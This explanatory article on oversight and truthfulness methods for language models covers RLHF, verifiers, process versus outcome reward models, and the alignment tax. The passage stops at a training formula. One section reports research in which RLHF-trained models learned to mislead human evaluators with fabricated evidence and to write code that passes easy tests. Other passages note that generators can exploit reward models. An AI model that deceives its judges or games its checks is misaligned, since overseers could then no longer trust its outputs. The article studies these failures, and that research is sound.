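# Oversight and truthfulness methods that also made language models more capable

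## What oversight methods are for, and how one can improve performance

Oversight methods are ways to check an artificial intelligence system's work and to train it on judgements that people have reason to trust. Researchers have developed several for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because these models write fluently even when they are wrong, and readers often miss the errors. Some of these methods also raised the models' scores on the tasks. In mathematics, for example, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that the safer way of training also performed better, a result it called a "negative alignment tax".

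There were good reasons to doubt that oversight methods would improve performance. A model that must work in a way people can follow has fewer ways to reach an answer than an unrestricted model, so the requirement should hurt performance or, at best, make no difference. Ought, a research organisation that favoured supervising how a system works over supervising its results, conceded in 2022 that training a whole system on one overall measure could almost always do better on that measure.

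### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next. To produce text, a program chooses a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. The choice is usually random, so the same question can lead to different answers.

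Predicting the next token of a web page is different from helping someone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard correction, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) made high-scoring answers more likely.

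The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the reward model had learned to predict which outputs people prefer based on the evidence in front of them, and people can prefer an output that is false.

### Generators, verifiers and the best of many answers

On multi-step problems, a language model's accuracy depends heavily on the text it writes before its final answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer alone.

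These problems have long been too easy for models, but the set-up is still in use. One model, the generator, wrote 100 candidate solutions to each training problem. The researchers marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned from those marks to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest, a method called best-of-N (here, N = 100).

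When a model makes several attempts at a problem, its accuracy depends heavily on the verifier that chooses among them. Suppose a generator gets a problem right three times in ten and its attempts are independent. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one right solution is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A verifier that always recognised a right solution would raise accuracy from 30% to 97% with no change to the generator, while a verifier that picked at random would leave it at 30%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and real verifiers err. Even so, Cobbe and colleagues found that, given enough training data, adding a verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Better oversight can therefore improve performance in at least one way, because a verifier that checks answers more accurately also selects better ones and provides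 better rewards in reinforcement learning.

For the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions only up to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Their verifier was trained with outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on whether the final result is right. Later work such as *V-STaR* (2024), a method for training verifiers on a model's own solutions, calls this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). Process supervision gives feedback on each reasoning step, and a model trained on step labels is called a process reward model (PRM).

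Outcome labels are known to miss reasoning mistakes when the final answer is right. In one of the problems, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, who get six each. A solution could take a dozen to be 10, arrive at 80 cookies, and then state that 80 divided by 16 is 6. The mistakes cancel, so the solution would still earn the label "correct". A wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right is called a trace error. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "correct" solutions contain flawed reasoning.

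### The oversight problem

Unlike grade-school sums, a legal brief, a research proof or a large program usually has no answer key, so somebody has to judge it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of systems that carry out tasks on their own, explains that judging such work is hard because the system may work faster than a person can review and may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let people supervise this work despite these difficulties. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

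A judge who doesn't understand a task well enough will miss errors, and training can make that worse. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely. If the judge cannot tell a right answer from one that only looks right, both get the same reward, and the model may learn to give answers that only look right where those are easier to produce.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect under ordinary training. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes each to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Ten engineering and computer science students got ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. After RLHF, people approved outputs 6 to 9 percentage points more often on the reading task and 14 points more often on programming, but the share of correct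 outputs barely changed. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The trained models defended wrong answers with fabricated or selectively chosen evidence, and they wrote partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For programming, the training reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, so a model that learned to pass easy tests was doing what it was rewarded for. But this crude reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as the humans' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63). The time limits also matter, because the correct labels came from people who had no such limits. This fairly represents the oversight problem, in which careful judgement exists but is scarce.

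Each of four methods tries to make the judge's job easier:

- Process supervision rewards a model for each correct step of a solution, so that a judge can look at one step at a time.
- Factored cognition splits a task into small, mostly independent subtasks that people or models can check separately.
- A model that answers from web pages and cites them gives the reader a passage to hold against the answer.
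- A model that criticises its own work directs the judge to likely mistakes.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) counts process supervision and task decomposition as scalable oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether the main proposals work on open-ended research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

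### The alignment tax

Extra steps, citations and critiques take effort to produce. An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by using a safer method. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry of the same name lists a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky whose title refers to added development time, so the early discussion was not only about test scores.

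Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when it is aligned. They put 14 sample conversations, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, before each task in the model's prompt. On two tests of writing Python code, this made small models worse but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conversations lowered scores slightly at every model size, although changes in formatting affected scores far more. The paper's section on these results is titled "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so the idea that alignment could improve performance was already present in 2021.

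Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss in performance known as an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. They noted that the tax matters because developers may not adopt a technique with a high one.

Jan Leike, a co-author of that paper, later proposed a way to express lost performance in money. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates this loss from development cost and from delay before release, and measures it by how much extra computing the safer model needs at run time to match the old one. If the safer model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100%.

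The tax is negative when the safer method performs better than the alternative, so the result depends heavily on which alternative is used. Askell and colleagues compared the same model with and without sample conversations. OpenAI compared verifiers trained on steps with verifiers trained on outcomes. A method can perform better in one of these comparisons and still be expensive to set up.

### What counts as a gain

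The most obvious gain is higher accuracy, but a method can also improve a model's reasoning without changing its accuracy. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 problems out of 100, but 15 of A's right answers rest on a wrong step and only 3 of B's do. An engineer who reuses the reasoning with one number changed is much safer with B. A method that turns A into B removes hidden errors, but a benchmark that scores only final answers will not measure that improvement.

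A method can also reach the same accuracy with less labelling or computing, but any saving has to be weighed against the computing the method adds. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier let a model match the accuracy of one 30 times larger, which saves a great deal of computing in training, but it needed 100 solutions to every question. On Leike's scale that is a tax of 9,900%, not counting the computing needed to run the verifier.

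Higher ratings from people do not establish any of these gains. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study preferred the new models, which had improved on tasks that had to stick to a given text, where they made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study also approved more of the outputs they saw, but the models had hardly improved.

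### Legible, checkable and faithful

"Readable reasoning" can mean legible reasoning, which a given person or a weaker model can read and follow. Legible reasoning can still be wrong, as in an old schoolroom proof that 2 equals 1. Let a = b. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) gives a + b = b, which is 2b = b, and so 2 = 1. Anyone who knows a little algebra can follow every line, but many readers will miss that a − b is zero, so cancelling it means dividing by zero.

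Work is checkable when a given judge can reliably tell whether it is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) define this precisely using a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which scores them from 0 to 1. Completeness requires that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and always score 1. Soundness requires that any incorrect solution scores 0, even when it comes from a prover of the same model family that is trying to fool the verifier. No real judge meets either condition perfectly, so in practice the researchers look for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is seldom fooled by deliberately misleading ones. They also call this property "legibility", but people can sometimes check work they cannot read. For example, Anthropic has published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model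 Claude wrote largely on its own over 11 days. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Someone who cannot read Lean can still rely on the program's result, provided the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem.

Written reasoning is faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model memorized the answer to an exam question during training, then writes four steps that end in that answer. The steps may be clear and correct, but they are unfaithful because the model recalled the answer rather than working it out. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish checking a solution, which ignores how the prover reasoned, from explaining the prover, which means describing its reasoning whether or not it was right. Unfaithful steps are just as useful as faithful ones to a student who only wants to understand the question, but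 a developer who takes them as evidence that the model can solve new questions of the same kind may be badly wrong.

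## Rewarding each step of a mathematical solution

Mathematics is convenient for comparing process and outcome supervision because a program can check the final answer and a person can check the steps. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published the first thorough comparison on word problems in November 2022, and OpenAI published a larger one in May 2023. In DeepMind's study, feedback on steps made the reasoning much sounder but barely increased the number of right answers. In the OpenAI study it also led to more right answers, the result OpenAI called a negative alignment tax.

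### DeepMind's experiment with grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used a language model with 70 billion parameters and the grade-school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues had released. They measured two error rates on 1,319 test problems. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems a system gets wrong. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found a mistake in the reasoning. The researchers measured the two separately because a program can filter out wrong answers, but bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to catch.

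To supervise the process, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written out step by step. To supervise the outcome, they gave the model five worked examples, the only human reasoning it was given, and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle five times.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer was used (majority voting). The model trained on human solutions got 22.3% of the problems wrong and the model trained on final answers 23.5%, a difference of about 16 problems. Final answers also take far less work to supply, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a written solution. There was therefore little reason to collect written solutions if only right answers mattered. But training on human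 solutions gave a lower trace error rate, 11.4% compared with 19.8% for final answers alone.

In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12.

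### Adding reward models

Next, the DeepMind team trained reward models to choose among the 96 solutions. They trained the ORM on automatic labels for 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 training problems, or some 680,000 solutions. For the PRM, human annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect.

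Labelling the steps was slow, and only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as annotators. The team later discarded the work of four of them, leaving 1,560 annotated solutions with 9,856 labelled steps. Because this was so little data, the team started the PRM from the ORM's parameters, so the PRM had already learned from outcomes before it was trained on step labels.

To pick an answer, the system added up the reward model's scores for all the solutions that reached it. For example, if three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, their total of 1.2 is higher than the 0.9 scored by a single solution that reaches 18. The system then returned the highest-scoring solution with the chosen answer.

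The team also used the reward models to train generators. With the ORM, the generator wrote 96 full solutions and learned from the one with the highest score. With the PRM, it proposed 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and carried on from there until it reached an answer. These are the main results that Uesato and colleagues reported:

| How the generator learned | What chose the answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
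|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples, then final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Five examples, then ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
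| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The best systems have trace error rates of 3.4% to 3.8%. The paper's summary compares these with 12.4%, which it gives as the lowest rate for any model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, but that figure applies only to the generator that never learned from human solutions. The generator that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7%, as low as the systems with step labels, so rewarding final answers did little harm to reasoning that was already sound.

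The trace error rates are also noisy. Two raters judged 200 correctly answered problems per system and agreed on 87% of the solutions. Much of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most solutions were fine. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Counting only errors that both raters saw lowers the 12.4% rate to 2.1% and the PRM's 3.5% to 0.5%, or roughly four flawed solutions versus one. Counting errors that either rater saw gives 22.8% and 6.5%. The PRM's rate is lower either way, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The differences among rates from 3.4% to 3.8% are not meaningful.

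### An outcome-trained model that checks steps

The ORM reduced trace errors almost as much as the PRM did, although its training labels didn't mark which steps were wrong. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time.

Suppose a solution first goes wrong at its fourth step. The outcome label marks the whole solution as incorrect, including the first step, which a person would mark as correct. To match its training labels exactly, the ORM would have to work out the answer itself. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the network can more easily learn to recognize correct steps, in which case its score for the first step will agree with the person's label. This would also explain why training the generator on ORM scores instead of final answers cut its trace error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. A theoretical paper, *Do We Need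 to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), also treats the type of reward model and the type of feedback as separate choices.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other domains a bad process can improve the measured outcome. For instance, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

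Sounder reasoning also made it more useful to let a system decline problems. When the system with human solutions and a PRM could decline the 30% of problems where its score was lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fifth of the original rate. For the generator trained only on final answers, the same rule cut the error rate to about a third of the original. The team tentatively suggests that a reward model can judge its own confidence better when the steps are reliable. But on algebra problems from a harder collection, every system got 60% to 70% wrong, and the type of supervision made no visible difference.

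### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used that harder collection, MATH, which consists of competition problems for high-school students. The best model had solved 6.9% of the problems when MATH came out in 2021. The team built its generator and its main reward models from GPT-4, before any RLHF, and trained them further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. It also trained the generator to put each step on its own line, then kept it unchanged for the rest of the experiment.

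Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. Many of them were doctoral students in mathematics and physics, according to a talk by Hunter Lightman that OpenAI published in July 2023. The labellers could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to it. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

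The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team took 4,500 of those problems from the MATH test set to get more training data, which left 500 for testing.

Labelling stopped at the first wrong step, mainly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision indicate that every step is right. For a 12-step solution that goes wrong at step 8, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Process labels also show that the first seven steps are right and the eighth is wrong. Lightman and colleagues believe that knowing where the mistake is explains most of the benefit of process supervision. Stopping early also keeps the labelling effort similar for the two methods, because a person without an answer key would have to find the first mistake anyway to know that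 the solution was wrong.

### Choosing which solutions to label

Human labelling was expensive, and labelling a solution with an obvious mistake does little to improve a good reward model. The team therefore looked for wrong solutions that seemed right. The generator wrote many solutions to each problem, a program discarded those with the correct final answer, and the current process reward model (PRM) scored the rest. Labellers mostly saw the highest-scoring solutions. Because each of these had a wrong final answer, the PRM's score for at least one of its steps had to be wrong.

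The team did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. They could not afford to test this with people, so the estimate comes from a smaller experiment in which a model did the labelling. In the talk, Lightman described the improvement as "a little bit better, but not a lot better". When the team retrained the selecting model between rounds in the small experiment, training became unstable and the results did not improve. The human data collection had used that kind of retraining throughout, so it is unclear how much the retraining helped there.

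### Turning step scores into one score

The PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, but best-of-N needs a single number for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities:

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here T is the number of steps. If each p is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones were, then S is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Labelling only up to the first mistake suits this interpretation, because the PRM then learns to judge each step when all the steps before it are acceptable.

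Suppose one solution has five steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.95, which multiply to a score of 0.54. Another has five steps at 0.95 each and scores 0.77. Four of the first solution's steps are as good or better, but the one doubtful step puts it well behind. Averaging would almost hide the problem, since the averages are 0.90 and 0.95.

The exact scoring formula made little difference. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, and tried counting neutral steps as wrong. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems, with the product slightly ahead when neutral steps counted as correct.

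Multiplying the step probabilities penalises long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.36, below the five-step solution with the doubtful step. Errors in the PRM's estimates also build up. The logarithm of S is the sum of the logarithms of the step probabilities, so if each logarithm has an independent error with variance σ², the error in log S has variance Tσ², which is four times as large for twenty steps as for five.

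In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version. Under certain assumptions about the errors, a PRM's expected squared error on the logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. They also point out that newer models often notice and correct their mistakes, and that a PRM trained only up to the first mistake never learns to recognise these corrections. In their tests, PRMs did particularly badly on solutions that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. However, the test counted every rejection of such a solution as a failure, even if the model had never corrected its mistake. A verifier meant to check the reasoning should reject some of those solutions.

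### How many more problems the step labels solved

For each of the 500 test problems, OpenAI's generator produced 1,860 solutions. A program then checked whether the solution each method chose had the right final answer. The team ran a second test, with 100 solutions per question, on recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on the AMC, a mathematics competition.

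| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the process reward model (PRM) solved 29 more problems than the outcome reward model (ORM), and its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. For one trigonometry problem, the PRM ranked a correct solution first even though only one in a thousand of the generator's attempts reached the right answer.

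The PRM was also less likely than the ORM to accept a wrong solution. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as it chose from more solutions, much as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had when the number of candidates passed 400, but the PRM did not. The PRM still made mistakes, especially in counting. In one case it accepted a solution claiming there were five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, even though one of the people had two balls to choose from each time.

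The exams matter because their questions came out after the team had collected GPT-4's pretraining data, whereas GPT-4 may have seen some MATH problems in pretraining because people discuss them online. The PRM scored highest on every exam, but the ORM did surprisingly poorly. It scored below a simple majority vote on all three AP exams and came second overall only because of the AMC questions. The PRM beat majority voting on the AP exams by 4.5 to 8.3 percentage points, with 45 to 60 questions per exam.

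### A fairer comparison between the two kinds of label

The main experiment did not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the PRM's set contained many convincing mistakes. The ORM also learned from final-answer labels, which marked some solutions as correct despite errors in their reasoning.

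To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM as a substitute for the human labellers. They trained small reward models, whose pretraining had taken about 200 times less computing than GPT-4's, on up to 200 solutions per problem. All the reward models saw the same solutions, and only the labels differed:

- Under process supervision, the large PRM labelled each step up to the first one that it considered wrong with a probability above 20%.
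- Under outcome supervision by the large PRM, a solution counted as correct only if the PRM found no wrong step in it.
- Under outcome supervision by final answer, a solution counted as correct if its answer was right.

The cookie solution counts a dozen as 10 but still passes the final-answer check. If the large PRM catches the mistake, it gives the solution an outcome label of "incorrect", and its process labels also show that the first error was in the step that counted the dozen.

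Process supervision gave the best results at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large PRM were noticeably better than labels from final answers. Part of the PRM's advantage therefore comes from catching solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and at least some of the rest comes from knowing where the mistake is. Lightman suggested in his talk that a lot more outcome data might close the remaining gap. The model that supplied the step labels was imperfect, but this experiment is much better evidence for the value of step labels than the headline result of 78.2% against 72.4%.

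Lightman and colleagues regard outcome labels from the large PRM as the fairer baseline, because they think MATH has unusually many solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Newer models still produce such solutions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 questions where a weaker model's right answers had all rested on faulty reasoning. Among the OpenAI models tested, GPT-5-thinking used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini did so in 12 of 25. The questions were chosen to provoke the problem, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. Automatic checking is also difficult. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that open models struggled to detect these errors.

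### Why DeepMind and OpenAI got different results

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of step supervision. OpenAI had 75,000 annotated solutions, about 48 times DeepMind's 1,560. In OpenAI's small-scale experiment, a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better than outcome supervision as the amount grew. DeepMind's result is consistent with what OpenAI found for small amounts, since its PRM roughly matched an ORM trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions.

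This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by repeating the grade-school experiment with more step labels. OpenAI also used harder problems and, in its main experiment, a stronger model. The stronger model probably doesn't explain the difference, because small models also benefited from step labels. The harder problems may well explain it, because when most attempts at a problem fail, labeling one more "incorrect" adds little information, while locating the mistake is still useful.

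### How far the negative alignment tax goes

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. They have good evidence for this when the task is choosing among solutions to mathematical problems. The process-supervised reward model was more accurate than the outcome-supervised one at every number of candidate solutions, and it took about as much compute to run, since each model reads a solution once. But it would be easy to apply the claim to cases the experiment didn't test.

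The step labels affected only which of the generator's solutions the system returned, not how the generator reasoned. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in its announcement that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse. In his talk, Lightman said the team had used the labels only to train reward models that rate solutions, and he described training better generators as an open question. He also said the method beat "end-to-end optimization", although the experiment did not include a generator trained that way.

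This matters because a fixed generator cannot learn to exploit the reward model, whereas one trained on a PRM's scores can, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. Of the two experiments, only DeepMind's trained a generator on step scores, and it found no negative tax. Final-answer error was 12.9% with PRM scores and 12.7% with ORM scores. When each generator gave a single answer without a reward model's help, the one trained on PRM scores did worse, with 34.4% error against 31.2%. The experiment had too few step labels to show that the method fails, but the case for training generators this way remains unproven.

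OpenAI graded only final answers, so its paper has no trace error rates to show whether the PRM chose solutions with sounder reasoning than the ORM did. The small-scale experiment makes it likely, since a model trained to find wrong steps should reject more of them. DeepMind measured trace error rates of 3.5% for the PRM and 4.4% for the ORM, a difference well within the disagreement between its raters. The safety half of the claim therefore rests more on argument than on measurement.

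The accuracy figures leave out the cost of labelling. A program can produce outcome labels for MATH at almost no expense, but the step labels took a large amount of skilled work. Lightman said that the team could afford only one full-scale attempt. In Leike's terms, the PRM had a negative performance tax and a positive development tax, although later methods reduced the development tax by labelling steps automatically.

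Both experiments stayed within mathematics, and OpenAI said it did not know how far its results would generalise. Lee and colleagues later tested this and found that the PRM again beat the ORM in mathematics when reward models of the same size were trained on PRM800K. Across 14 subjects, including law and other fields far from mathematics, the two performed about equally. The most reliable verifier overall was an ORM that wrote out its own check of a solution before judging it.

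Label errors may partly explain this. Outside mathematics, Lee and colleagues had no human step labels and used another language model to label the steps. When they added errors to the human labels in PRM800K, the PRM's accuracy dropped sharply. Step supervision might therefore work better in law or medicine with careful expert labels, but those would cost even more than the labels OpenAI paid for.

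## Whether step-level rewards were still needed after 2024

Early in 2023, a few months before OpenAI published its step labels, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at Ought predicted in *Iterated Decomposition* that outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless there was scalable infrastructure for supervising steps. They thought process supervision had the lead because the models of the time were too weak to do complex tasks in one go, so developers had to combine many small steps that people could inspect.

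They thought this would be bad for safety because feedback on results alone can teach a model to mislead its judges. Process supervision, as they defined it, could instead reward "human-endorsed steps". The quality of a long-range forecast, for example, depends on the assumptions and evidence behind it.

In mathematics and programming, the forecast looked right by early 2025. Researchers had automated the step labelling that people used to do, and then DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a leading reasoning model without rewarding individual steps. But some experiments from 2026 still find gains from step rewards.

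### Labelling steps without people

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) removed the need for human labellers by defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, a model receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step, then writes several continuations. A program compares each final answer with the known one. The "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

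Suppose Lena reads 12 pages a day for five days and then 20 more, for a total of 80. One solution begins with 12 × 5 = 60, and all eight continuations reach 80, so the soft and hard labels are both 1. Another begins with 12 × 5 = 50. Five continuations add 20 and answer 70, but three redo the multiplication and answer 80. The wrong step gets a soft label of 3/8 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as the correct step. On hard problems, a valid first step can be labeled wrong. It may start a long argument that the model cannot finish, and if all eight continuations fail, both labels are 0.

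The labels therefore measure how likely one particular model is to reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. Extra continuations can make hard labels less accurate, because a single success is enough to mark a step as correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, or 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 81% for 16. When Shao and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more.

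Even so, the labels were useful, and the team could produce them for about 440,000 solutions. When a 67-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had used, the PRM's choices were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an ORM. The team also trained generators on step scores, which OpenAI had not tried and which had not helped DeepMind. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH with step rewards, and to 31.3% with an ORM. After this training, however, using the PRM to choose among the generator's solutions worked slightly worse than taking a majority vote. The team suspected that the PRM was now too weak to supervise the improved generator.

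### What the automatic labels were good for

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) compared step labels from continuations, from a language model that judged each step, and from people. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem from seven mathematics tests. In ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM cannot score well by approving every solution.

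| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, even though there were fewer of them. They were no better for choosing answers, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2% on that task, beating all four process reward models.

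Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the tests to best-of-8 checking only final answers. On hard problems, solutions often contain trace errors, meaning they reach the right answer through a faulty step, and best-of-8 gives a PRM no credit for rejecting them. On ProcessBench solutions with such errors, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the mistake 3.8% of the time, and the one trained on human labels found it 38.2% of the time. Several public PRMs had also become more like ORMs, giving more than 40% of solutions their lowest score at the final step, which usually states the answer.

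Multiplying the step scores, as OpenAI did, does not suit labels from continuations. Each score already estimates the chance of a correct final answer, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. Using only the last step's score worked better.

The team improved its labels by keeping only the solutions where the continuations and the judge model agreed on the location of the first mistake. A 72-billion-parameter PRM trained this way scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, while an ORM of the same size scored 38.9. In best-of-8, the PRM reached 69.3% and the ORM 68.9%. The two models were not trained on the same data, so the comparison is rough. Still, good step labels made the verifier far better at finding mistakes but hardly better at choosing answers. In 2023, OpenAI had found a gap of nearly six points between a PRM and an ORM at choosing answers on MATH.

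### Outcome-only reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a pretrained model without any human-written reasoning to imitate. Its reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

A program checked accuracy by comparing the model's final answer with the known one or by running its code on test cases. The model was also rewarded for format, which meant putting its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

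For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

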